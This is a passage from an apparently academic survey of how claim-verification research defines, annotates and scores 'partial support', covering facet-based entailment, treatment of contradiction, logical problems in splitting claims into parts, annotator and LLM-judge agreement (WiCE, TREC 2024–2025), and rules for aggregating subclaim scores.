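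"A long string produces a low pitch", for example, has four facets: the string is long, the string is producing something, a pitch is being produced, and the pitch is low. "The string is tighter, so the pitch is higher" has three: the string is tighter, the pitch is higher, and the tightness causes the higher pitch. Because the causal link is a separate facet, an answer that mentions both facts without connecting them covers two of the three facets. A checker that uses facets can therefore treat some overstatements as ordinary cases of a missing part.

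Nielsen and Ward gave annotators eight labels for each facet, none of which means "partial". A pupil might express a facet, imply it, contradict it or leave it unaddressed, and another label marks a near miss. One pupil wrote, "If the string is long, the pitch will be high." The annotators credited the pupil with the higher pitch and a causal relation, but marked the facet about tightness as a near miss because the pupil mentioned a different property of the string. Strictly, the answer doesn't entail that tightness causes a higher pitch, but the annotators gave credit because the pupil was trying to name a cause, which is what a tutor needs to know. Facets are therefore not quite subclaims that can be checked independently.

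Nielsen, Ward and Martin (2009), in *Recognizing entailment in intelligent tutoring systems*, trained classifiers to make these judgements automatically. Accuracy reached 75.5% within the science topics used for training and 68.8% on other topics. Levy, Zesch and colleagues (2013) applied facets to entailment more generally in *Recognizing Partial Textual Entailment*, because ordinary entailment can't express that a text "almost" entails a hypothesis. They defined partial textual entailment as a text entailing some fragment of the hypothesis, and used facets as the fragments. In the same year, Dzikovska and colleagues' competition included a pilot task on partial entailment.

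The direction of the comparison changed when the idea moved into factuality checking. A tutor measures coverage by splitting the reference answer and looking for its parts in the pupil's answer, whereas a factuality checker measures support by splitting the machine-written text and looking for its parts in the source. Zhang's omission-based labels go back to measuring coverage but keep the factuality checker's terms.

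### Contradicted parts

A part of a claim can lack support because the evidence doesn't mention it or because the evidence contradicts it. The table compares how the published definitions apply to a claim with one supported and one contradicted part, and to a claim that the evidence contradicts entirely.

| Scheme | One part supported, one contradicted | Whole claim contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | partial support | no support |
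| Kamoi and colleagues | partially supported | not supported |
| Zhang and colleagues, CoVer | partially supported | refuted |
| Dzikovska and colleagues | fits both "contradictory" and "partially correct incomplete" | contradictory |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | fits both "partially supported" and "not supported" | not supported |
| Thakur and colleagues, assessors | partial support | no label fits exactly |
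| Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o | no label fits exactly | no support |

Kamoi and colleagues have no label for contradiction, so they label a contradicted subclaim as not supported and arrive at the same result as Liu and colleagues. In a small test with three labels, CoVer's designers called a claim partially supported if some of its subclaims were supported and others were "unsupported or refuted".

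The TREC definitions don't fully cover contradiction, and the gaps differ between the assessors' instructions and GPT-4o's prompt. The assessors' instructions define no support as a passage that is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence. A passage that contradicts the whole sentence doesn't fit this definition well, because it is relevant. GPT-4o's prompt left out the condition about irrelevance, so total contradiction fits under no support. But the prompt described partial support as a case in which the other parts of the sentence are "missing", which doesn't clearly include parts that the passage contradicts. An assessor and GPT-4o could therefore label a contradiction differently even if both followed their instructions.

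Peerify labels a reviewer's claim "not supported" only if the paper contradicts it or if what the reviewer asserts is demonstrably absent, as when a reviewer complains that there is no ablation study (a test that removes parts of a system one at a time) and the paper has a section on one. When the paper doesn't contain enough information, the label is "not determined". Most other schemes would call that "not supported", so their rates aren't comparable with Peerify's. Peerify's definitions of "partially supported" and "not supported" also overlap. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues illustrate partial support with the claim that a method beats all baselines when the paper shows it beating only most of them, but that paper also contradicts the claim.

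A merged label hides more when contradictions are common. In Nielsen and Ward's early sample of 915 facets, pupils contradicted only 2.7%. In Dzikovska and colleagues' training data, 27% of answers in the electronics tutor set were contradictory and 23% were partially correct but incomplete. In the set from school science tests, the figures were 10% and 27%. When the organisers reduced their five labels to three, they kept contradiction separate and merged partially correct answers with irrelevant ones, as NLI does with its neutral label.

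When the evidence doesn't cover part of a claim, an editor can look for another source, but when it contradicts part of a claim, the editor has to change the text or explain why the source is wrong. A single label for a mixed claim can't show clearly both how much of the claim is supported and whether any of it is contradicted. Recording these separately is simpler, for instance as the number of subclaims the evidence entails and the number it contradicts.

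### Why the parts need a restriction

Levy and colleagues' definition requires the text to entail some fragment of the hypothesis, but doesn't by itself specify what a fragment is. If any logical consequence of a claim may count as a part, every claim is at least partially supported by any evidence whatever. The proof takes one line. By the distributive law of logic,

(*h* ∨ *e*) ∧ (*h* ∨ ¬*e*) = *h* ∨ (*e* ∧ ¬*e*) = *h*

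because *e* ∧ ¬*e* is always false. So any claim *h* is equivalent to the conjunction of "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not *e*", and the evidence *e* entails the first of these.

The result looks odd when applied to NIST's example, in which the evidence is Yahoo's purchase of Overture and the claim is that Yahoo manufactures cars. The claim is equivalent to the following pair of statements:

- Yahoo manufactures cars or Yahoo bought Overture.
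- Yahoo manufactures cars or Yahoo did not buy Overture.

The evidence entails the first statement, so one of the two parts is supported. This is true even when the evidence contradicts the claim, so the label "not supported" would never apply, and the lenient rate (the share of claims with full or partial support) would always be 100%. Full support is unaffected, since evidence that entails a claim also entails all of its consequences.

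Counting the fraction of a claim's parts that the evidence entails doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the evidence *e* consists of *m* separate facts, *e*₁ to *e*ₘ. The claim *h* is equivalent to the conjunction of *h* ∨ *e*₁, *h* ∨ *e*₂, ..., *h* ∨ *e*ₘ and *h* ∨ ¬*e*, and the evidence entails all of these except the last. So 99 irrelevant facts about Yahoo would support 99% of the claim that Yahoo manufactures cars. The weaker-version definition has the same problem, because "*h* or *e*" is a weaker version of *h* that *e* entails.

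The usual requirements for a good split allow this one. Kamoi and colleagues require that the subclaims together cover all the information in the claim and each faithfully present a part of that information. The two statements about Yahoo are jointly equivalent to the claim, and each follows from it. Only an intuitive sense of what "a part of the information" means rules them out.

Karl Popper and David Miller used the same split in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1983), for a different purpose. They took "*h* or not *e*" to be the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and showed that evidence never makes this part more probable:

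P(*h* ∨ ¬*e* | *e*) − P(*h* ∨ ¬*e*) = −(1 − P(*h* | *e*)) (1 − P(*e*)) ≤ 0

Suppose that *e* has a probability of 0.5 and raises the probability of *h* from 0.2 to 0.3. The probability of "*h* or *e*" rises from 0.55 to 1, and that of "*h* or not *e*" falls from 0.65 to 0.3. The gain of 0.45 minus the loss of 0.35 equals the 0.1 increase in the probability of *h*. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence supports only what it already entails, and that probability therefore can't justify induction. Critics replied that "*h* or not *e*" shouldn't be treated as the part of *h* that goes beyond *e*. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about which consequences of a statement count as parts of it.

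Ken Gemes proposed an answer in *A New Theory of Content I* (1994). In simplified form, a consequence *w* of a claim is a content part of the claim only if the claim has no stronger consequence built from the same atomic sentences as *w*. "Yahoo manufactures cars or Yahoo bought Overture" fails this test because "Yahoo manufactures cars" is stronger, follows from the claim and uses no new atomic sentences. In "the museum opened in 1902 and a Dutch architect designed it", "the museum opened in 1902" passes because the claim entails nothing stronger about the date alone.

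This restriction blocks the trivial split, but it also excludes many weaker versions that annotators accept. In a museum with three rooms, the claim that all rooms are heated is a conjunction of three atomic sentences, one per room. "Most rooms are heated" means that at least two are. This follows from the claim, but so does the full conjunction, which is stronger and uses the same atomic sentences, so "most rooms are heated" is not a content part of the claim. A passage that names two heated rooms gives the claim partial support in Gemes's sense, while a passage that reports only that most rooms are heated gives it none. Splitting claims more finely therefore can't reduce the weaker-version definition to the parts definition.

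Gemes's answer also depends on which sentences are atomic. "The island is humid and cold" is equivalent to "the island is humid, and it is either both humid and cold or neither". Evidence that the island is cold entails one of the two parts of the first wording but neither part of the second. No English speaker would choose the second wording, but there is no purely logical reason to prefer the first.

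Stephen Yablo's *Aboutness* (2014) relies on subject matter instead. One statement is part of another if it follows from the other and its subject matter is included in the other's. The claim that Yahoo manufactures cars is not about the purchase of Overture, so a statement that is even partly about the purchase can't be part of it. Yablo calls a statement partly true if it has parts that are wholly true, which closely resembles the parts definition with truth in place of support. Applying Yablo's definition requires judging what a sentence is about. People can usually do this, but it is hard to explain how in an annotation guideline.

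Working systems use a rougher restriction. Nielsen and Ward took facets from the grammar of the reference answer, and Kamoi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to split a sentence into "individual facts" without giving it the evidence. A splitter without the evidence can't build "*h* or *e*" out of it, and one that keeps to the claim's own words is unlikely to introduce a purchase that the claim doesn't mention. With these restrictions, *k* is above zero only when the evidence bears on something in the claim. But they don't fix *n*, so two reasonable ways of splitting the same claim can still give it different fractions of support.

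## How annotators assign the labels and how far they agree

In bottom-up labeling, annotators label a claim's subclaims, and a fixed rule combines those labels into one for the whole claim. In top-down labeling, they read the whole claim and choose its label themselves. Kamoi and colleagues built WiCE bottom-up, while Liu and colleagues' annotators and the TREC assessors worked top-down. The choice of method affects how often claims are labeled partially supported, so those rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods.

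### Labelling the parts of Wikipedia sentences

Kamoi and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and looked up the pages they cite in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then gave GPT-3.5 six worked examples and had it split each sentence into subclaims. Crowdworkers checked the splits for 700 sentences. The subclaims covered everything in the original for 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the subclaims stated their part of it correctly. At least one of these two types of error appeared in 8.6% of the sentences.

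Even a small error in splitting a claim into subclaims can change its label. One claim is that Elisabeth Murdoch set up Shine Limited after she quit as a broadcaster. GPT-3.5 split it into one subclaim about her founding the company and another about her quitting, but left out the order of events. A source that put the founding first would support both subclaims, so the claim would count as supported although the source contradicts it. Kamoi and colleagues corrected such errors by hand in the development and test sets. They didn't review the 1,260 training claims, so a similar share of those may still contain errors.

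The labels came from 23 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Five of them worked on each claim in the development and test sets, and three on each training claim. Workers saw the claim, the text before it, its subclaims and the numbered sentences of the cited evidence, which averaged about 120 sentences. For each subclaim, they decided whether the evidence fully supported it and selected any sentences that supported it, even in part. If the evidence did not fully support the subclaim, they also highlighted the unsupported words.

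A subclaim was labeled "not supported" if the worker had highlighted every word, and "partially supported" otherwise. A subclaim with only a person's name left unhighlighted would therefore have been labeled "partially supported", even if the evidence confirmed nothing the subclaim said about that person.

Kamoi and colleagues took the majority label for each subclaim. With five votes and three labels, there was no majority only when the votes split two, two and one. If the tie was between partial and no support, they chose partial support. For any other tie, they discarded the whole claim containing the subclaim, which removed 12.5% of the claims from the development set. Krippendorff's alpha on that set was 0.62, meaning that the workers disagreed 38% as much as they would have by chance.

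Partial support was also harder to locate. Workers who chose the winning label picked exactly the same supporting sentences for 56.1% of supported subclaims, but only 34.4% of partially supported ones. They also differed over which tokens lacked support. The researchers dropped the highlighting for 25.3% of partially supported subclaims because at least one worker's version differed from the combined one by more than three tokens. In the remaining subclaims, an average of 3.3 out of 13.0 tokens lacked support, or 25.2%.

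A claim is partially supported when its subclaims have different labels, so mistakes about subclaims tend to move claims into that category. Suppose a claim has three subclaims and annotators mislabel 5% of subclaims, independently. They would mislabel a fully supported claim 14% of the time, because one mistake is enough. They would label a claim with one unsupported subclaim as fully supported less than 5% of the time, because they would have to mislabel that subclaim and get the other two right.

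### How filtering changed the mix of labels

Kamoi and colleagues filtered the data heavily before anyone labelled it. The table follows the development set through the process, with some steps combined.

| Reason for removing claims | Claims left |
|---|---|
| (starting set) | 4,545 |
| Wikipedia page missing, or text in bullet points | 3,905 |
| Citation not at the end of a sentence, or three or more citations | 2,577 |
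| Cited page missing from the archive or unreadable | 1,661 |
| Only one subclaim, or more than six | 1,343 |
| NLI model judged every subclaim entailed | 739 |

After filtering, 16.3% of the claims were left, and workers annotated about half of those. Most of the filtering steps have no obvious connection to whether a claim is supported, but the last two do. In the second-to-last step, the researchers removed claims with a single subclaim. Such a claim can be partially supported only if part of its subclaim lacks support, so removing these claims probably raised the share of partial labels. In the last step, the researchers used the NLI model to remove 604 claims to make the dataset less trivial, and most of those claims were probably fully supported.

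If the model was right about all 604 claims it removed, and the 739 remaining claims had the same mix of labels as the annotated ones, then roughly 63% of the 1,343 claims were fully supported and 30% were partially supported. In the finished development set, 33.0% are fully supported and 54.7% are partially supported. Even if the model was right about only 80% of the claims it removed, about 54% of the 1,343 were fully supported. WiCE is a good source of partially supported claims for testing a checker, but such claims are much less common on Wikipedia than in the dataset.

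### One label for each statement and citation

Liu and colleagues used whole sentences as their statements, arguing that linguists have no clear definition of a single claim. They recruited 34 annotators through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk. Candidates read the guidelines, judged five sample responses, and received individual feedback from the researchers. In the main task, annotators first removed sentences that didn't need a citation, such as questions to the user, then compared each remaining sentence with each page it cited.

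Annotators were instructed to interpret each sentence in context. For instance, "Yes, it is wrong" has checkable content only when read as the answer to a question, such as whether exaggerating in a letter of recommendation is wrong. Annotators who chose full or partial support copied the shortest set of sentences from the page that justified their choice. Annotators could also report that a page was inaccessible or that the statement was too unclear to judge.

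Zhang and colleagues later used the data to test automatic measures of citation support. They counted 12,681 statement-citation pairs that had one of the three support labels.

| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 6,616 | 52.2% |
| Partial support | 1,445 | 11.4% |
| No support | 4,620 | 36.4% |

Partial support is much rarer here than among WiCE's claims, and rarer even than among its subclaims. WiCE's filtering explains some of the difference, as does its rule that a claim is partially supported if any one of its subclaims is. The search engines often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which probably matters as well, because a copied sentence usually has full support. People who read a sentence whole may also overlook small gaps that they would notice in a list of subclaims. Only labelling the same sentences both ways would show how much each factor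 matters.

Liu and colleagues assigned most responses to one annotator each, but had three people annotate a sample of 250. Pairs of annotators in that sample agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement. If that figure covers all three labels and the sample had the same mix of labels as the full data, kappa would be about 0.69.

That is good agreement overall, but annotators used the partial label for only one pair in nine, so agreement on that label could be much lower. Under the same assumptions, two annotators could reach 82% agreement even if the second confirmed only about a fifth of the first one's partial labels, as long as they agreed on nearly all the other pairs. Many of the 1,445 partial labels could therefore be one person's opinion.

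### Assessors and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

Thakur and colleagues had NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judge answers from 45 entries in the 2024 TREC competition, covering 36 queries. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 of the queries. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label while making their own decision, a procedure called post-editing.

| Condition | Judge | Full | Partial | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
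| From scratch | Assessors | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 | 6,742 |
| From scratch | GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 6,742 |
| Post-editing | Assessors | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 | 4,165 |
| Post-editing | GPT-4o | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 | 4,165 |

The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of pairs when the assessors labeled from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The next table breaks down the pairs labeled from scratch. Thakur and colleagues give five of the nine percentages in their text, and the other four can be calculated from the label counts.

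| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

In the most common disagreement, which made up 15.1% of all pairs, GPT-4o labeled the sentence partially supported and the assessor labeled it not supported. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 31% of pairs and the lower one in 13%. When GPT-4o labeled a sentence partially supported, the assessor agreed only a third of the time and more often chose not supported.

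Thakur and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but 56% includes a good deal of luck. Kappa corrects for this. (The kappas for TREC that follow are the author's own calculation from the published counts and percentages.) The expected agreement by chance is the sum, over the three labels, of the assessors' share times GPT-4o's share:

e = 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.339

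κ = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33

The same figures show which distinctions caused the trouble. To test a single label, treat the other two as one. The judges then agree if both choose the label or neither does. If they use it for shares *a* and *b* of the pairs, and both use it for a share *c*, they agree on 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*c*. For full support from scratch, that is 1 − 0.408 − 0.461 + 2 × 0.304, or 74%. The resulting kappas are as follows:

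| Distinction | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Full support or not | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| No support or not | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Partial support or not | 0.14 | 0.51 |

When assessors worked from scratch, their agreement with GPT-4o on partial support was barely better than chance. Agreement was highest when the labels were reduced to full support and everything else, which is a point in favour of benchmarks that use this split. Merging full and partial support raised agreement much less, because the assessors and GPT-4o often disagreed about whether a sentence had any support.

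### What post-editing changed

Assessors agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they could see its label, but only one kind of disagreement became less common. Cases in which exactly one of the two chose partial support fell from 37% of pairs to 20%, while cases in which one chose full support and the other chose no support stayed at about 7.5%.

The pattern fits better with assessors accepting GPT-4o's label in doubtful cases than with the label mainly prompting them to reread the passage. Rereading should have helped them catch some of their own worst mistakes and made clashes between full and no support rarer. Thakur and colleagues also think that assessors tended to go along with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. The two conditions used different queries, so post-editing may not explain all of the difference. Still, the 72% shouldn't count as independent evidence that GPT-4o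 labels well, since its labels influenced the people checking them.

### A second look at 537 disagreements

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, about 15 per query, to find out which label was right. Another person and a second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, judged these pairs from scratch. Llama received the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| Condition | New judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with assessor |
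|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Person | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| From scratch | Llama 3.1 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Post-editing | Person | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Post-editing | Llama 3.1 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

For the from-scratch pairs, the new human judge chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the assessor's 31%. With post-editing, the figures were 52% and 37%. These results don't clearly show that GPT-4o's labels were better, because a judge who always answered "partial support" would have produced similar percentages. In the from-scratch disagreements, GPT-4o had chosen partial support in roughly 55% of cases and the assessor in 29%.

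The kappas are better evidence because they correct for this, and they are also higher for GPT-4o. However, they can't be compared with kappas from ordinary samples, because this sample contains only disagreements, so every match with one original judge is a mismatch with the other. The kappas also depend on one extra person's judgements. Llama's strong agreement with GPT-4o may only mean that language models share tendencies, a possibility that Thakur and colleagues raise themselves.

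The judges differed in which label they chose most often for these 537 pairs. The assessors labelled 47% of them "no support", both language models labelled about half "partial support", and the new human judge labelled half "full support". The new judge was therefore more lenient than GPT-4o, which was more lenient than the assessors. This suggests that people differ in how much inference they allow as well as in how carefully they read.

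In one example, an answer said that Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The assessor chose "no support", although the cited passage says almost exactly that. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors often missed information in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o made other errors, such as choosing "partial support" when a passage was only on the same theme, or overlooking the end of a sentence.

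In another example, an answer called Swift's relationship with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner "controversial due to the age difference". The passage says the relationship was possibly illegal in many states. The assessor chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. The researchers sided with the assessor, but the passage doesn't mention any controversy, so GPT-4o's label is defensible if support has to be explicit.

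A language model's labels can change just as much when part of a passage is missing. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two systems that answer questions about research papers. GPT-5.4 checked the answers' claims against the passages they cited, but a scripting error cut off each passage after 1,500 characters. For one system, this affected nearly all of the 132 cited claims. When GPT-5.4 labelled them again with the full passages, 57 labels changed, and the share of supported claims rose from 18.9% to 53.8%. Only 19 labels changed when the run was repeated with the shortened passages, so random variation can't explain most of the difference.

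### The 2025 round

Disagreements over single sentences partly average out when comparing systems. In 2024, GPT-4o and human assessors ranked entries similarly when partial support received half credit in each entry's score. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was above 0.79 in both conditions.

The next round used harder queries, each several sentences long and covering several topics, which systems answered in up to 400 words (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The organisers kept the three support labels and again judged only the first citation in each sentence. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights, and had no post-editing condition for support. The assessors completed 17 of the queries.

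The new model, GPT-OSS 120B, also gave nearly every entry a higher score for citation support than the assessors did. One entry scored 0.80 with the model but 0.49 with the assessors. The order of the entries was still similar, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably replace assessors for ranking systems. Its higher scores make it a poor substitute for measuring how much of an answer has support. The published scores are averages for each entry, so readers can't tell from them whether the model and the assessors agreed any better on partial support than in 2024.

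### Why agreement varies between studies

People can disagree with one another as much as they did with a machine at TREC. *SimInter* (2026) describes a way to simulate users for testing film recommendation systems. Three graduate students labelled 105 claims about the users' tastes and habits as supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted by simulated interviews. Pairs of annotators agreed on 45.7% to 69.5% of the claims, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.43.

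The students nearly always agreed to within one step on the scale. In 32% of comparisons between two annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". These cases made up about three quarters of their disagreements. The instructions described partial support as relevant content that doesn't fully justify the claim, for example because the claim is stronger or more specific than the evidence. They didn't specify how much evidence full support required, and the students had no practice round to settle this. One student apparently required almost the same wording in the interview and labelled only 24.8% of claims as supported. The other two accepted paraphrases and labelled 41.9% and 68.6% as supported.

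The labels also varied with the kind of claim. Annotators chose "supported" for 75.0% of the labels on what a user liked in films, which the user can state outright in an interview. Claims about a user's decision-making style require interpretation, and 11.9% of their labels were "supported" and two thirds were "partially supported".

Merging "supported" and "partially supported" into one category didn't solve the problem. Two of the students then agreed on 93.3% of claims, but their kappa was only 0.20. Almost every claim fell into the merged category, so they would have agreed on about 92% by chance. With so few unsupported claims, neither figure is a good measure of how well the students could recognise one.

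*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines how well language models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes, reports much higher agreement. Two people labelled 70 claim-quote pairs as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 91.4%, with a kappa of 0.85. A language model, deepseek-v4-flash, agreed with them about as well, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81. Whenever an annotator disagreed with the model, the annotator chose the higher label, the opposite of the pattern at TREC.

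The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to include 30 pairs that the model had labelled fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. That mix isn't typical of ordinary output, but it gave the annotators many partial cases, and they rarely disagreed about them. Their kappa for partial support against the other two labels combined is also 0.85, calculated the same way as for TREC. They may have agreed so much more than the TREC assessors because a quote contains little text to overlook. Min and colleagues' objection that partial support is too subjective fits the TREC and *SimInter* data, but these annotators applied the label consistently.

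## Turning verdicts on parts into a label or a score

A checker that splits a claim into subclaims gets a verdict on each one and needs a rule for combining them. Human labels are easy to combine with a fixed rule, like the one in WiCE. Automatic checkers usually give each subclaim a number between 0 and 1, and the final score depends on how the designer combines these numbers.

### From passages to one number

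Kamoi and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 to split the claim into subclaims. They then applied stretching to each subclaim. They used an NLI model to score it against each chunk of evidence, with chunks of at most 256 tokens, and kept the highest entailment probability. Finally, they combined these maxima into a score for the claim.

Suppose a claim says that a museum opened in 1902, that it closed after a fire in 2019, and that a Dutch architect designed it. The evidence is a long article that mentions the opening in one chunk and the fire in another. The scores might look like this:

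| Subclaim | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1902. | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| The museum closed after a fire in 2019. | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A Dutch architect designed the museum. | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Neither chunk covers both the opening and the fire, so the whole claim would score low against each chunk even if it didn't mention the architect. Splitting the claim makes it possible to match each part to its own evidence, but it doesn't help when a single subclaim needs information from two chunks.

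The table gives four ways of combining the maxima, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with results for the museum claim and for a second set of scores. In the second set, the article does state that the architect was Dutch, but so indirectly that the NLI model gives the subclaim only 0.40.

| Rule | Formula | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
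| Harmonic mean | *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ) | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic mean | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the product and the minimum reject both claims, and the arithmetic mean accepts both. Only the harmonic mean rejects the claim with an unsupported part and accepts the one that the NLI model underrated. Kamoi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they considered it a good balance between the minimum and the arithmetic mean. They found the minimum more intuitive but quite sensitive to mistakes by the NLI model or the splitter.

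The product tends to give longer claims a lower score. If the subclaims are independent, it is the probability that all of them hold. Ten subclaims at 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60, while the other three rules give 0.95. With the harmonic mean, a fixed cut-off becomes more lenient toward a single weak subclaim as claims get longer. If one of *n* subclaims scores *x* and all the others score 1, the result is *n*/(*n* − 1 + 1/*x*), which is above 0.5 whenever *x* is above 1/(*n* + 1). The weak subclaim needs more than 0.25 in a claim with three subclaims, but 0.10 is enough in a claim with ten.

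None of the four numbers is enough to tell whether a claim is partially supported. A claim whose three subclaims each score about 0.25 has the same harmonic mean as the museum claim, although none of its subclaims is well supported. To choose among the three labels, a checker has to turn each subclaim score into a verdict and then combine the verdicts. With a cut-off of 0.5, the museum claim has two supported subclaims and one unsupported, so it is partially supported.

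### Does splitting make checkers more accurate?

Kamoi and colleagues compared scores for whole claims with harmonic means of subclaim scores, using the same NLI models for both. They tested on WiCE, the 500 longest claims from VitaminC (a fact-verification dataset) and from PAWS (a paraphrase dataset), and one-sentence news summaries from FRANK. They used two labels, counting partial support as unsupported. The models in this table were trained on ANLI, another NLI dataset, but not on WiCE. T5-3B is the larger of the two models.

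| Test data | Model | AUROC, whole claim | AUROC, split claim | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | T5-Large | 79.2 | 83.3 | +4.1 |
| WiCE | T5-3B | 80.2 | 83.2 | +3.0 |
| VitaminC | T5-Large | 80.2 | 87.2 | +7.0 |
| VitaminC | T5-3B | 90.6 | 92.8 | +2.2 |
| PAWS | T5-Large | 83.7 | 86.1 | +2.4 |
| PAWS | T5-3B | 89.5 | 88.8 | −0.7 |
| FRANK | T5-Large | 86.7 | 89.7 | +3.0 |
| FRANK | T5-3B | 93.2 | 93.7 | +0.5 |

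Splitting helped in seven of the eight comparisons and caused a small loss in the other, T5-3B on PAWS. The smaller model gained more on every dataset, averaging 4.1 points compared with 1.3 for T5-3B. Training T5-3B on WiCE increased the benefit in one case and reduced it in another. On WiCE claims, splitting raised AUROC by 6.0 points (from 82.0 to 88.0) for a model trained only on WiCE, but by only 1.5 points (from 88.2 to 89.7) for a stronger model trained on both ANLI and WiCE.

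Better checkers may therefore gain little from splitting claims. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues tried splitting and accepted a claim only if every subclaim passed. GPT-4's results hardly changed, while specialised checkers did better in some cases and worse in others. Checking two to four subclaims per claim also multiplied the cost by two to four, so they advised against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

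Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain such mixed results. They compared three prompts for splitting a text with a language model: the WiCE prompt, the FActScore prompt (for very small facts) and the VeriScore prompt (for verifiable statements only). They took the harmonic mean of the subclaim scores and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. They tested on WiCE claims and on longer ChatGPT answers from the FELM dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy.

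| Data | Checker | Not split | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On WiCE, two of the three prompts helped AlignScore, which performed close to chance, and all three hurt MiniCheck. The FActScore prompt produced the most subclaims on both datasets and did worst in every row except the first.

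Hu and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Let *k*ₒ be the complexity of the original claim and *k*_d that of its subclaims. A single search for evidence goes wrong with probability *e*, while the split and all the searches for the subclaims together introduce an error with probability *E*. The gain from splitting is then

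gain = *A*(*k*_d)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*ₒ)(1 − *e*)

Suppose *E* is 0.15 and *e* is 0.05. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.65 on whole claims to 0.80 on subclaims gains about 6 points, while a strong one that improves from 0.88 to 0.92 loses about 5. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *E* or *e* separately, so the formula is only a rough model. The formula also uses accuracy on one subclaim, even though the final verdict may depend on several. If a claim has three subclaims and the checker is right about each with probability 0.92, independently, it gets all three right only 78% of the time.

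Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the number of subclaims. They joined up to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of subclaims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six subclaims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

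More recent work also finds that the benefit depends on how claims are split. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares two ways of splitting a claim with asking a language model about the whole claim. Splitting it into as many facts as it contains lowered accuracy by at most 7.4 points. Forcing it into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) lowered accuracy by as much as 27.6 points, because short claims don't have enough content to fill the slots. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a language model trained to split claims reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 71.75, against 69.76 for VeriScore. The two methods produced almost the same number of subclaims, 8.14 and 8.33 on average, so the improvement came from better subclaims, not smaller ones.

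The evidence has to match the subclaims too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses real-world claims where people had marked evidence separately for each subclaim. Splitting claims helped when the checker received this evidence and reliable subclaim labels, but with coarser evidence or noisy labels it could make no difference or make results worse.

### Lost context

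A splitter can change a text's meaning even if every subclaim looks reasonable. Hu and colleagues show this with a passage stating that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on several factors. The FActScore prompt produced the subclaim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits the aircraft's name and what the factor affects. VeriScore's prompt avoided this problem by leaving out the factors, so a checker using it would never examine them.

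Missing context can make a false statement look supported. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the subclaim refers only to "Ann Jansson", a page about another woman with that name could seem to confirm it.

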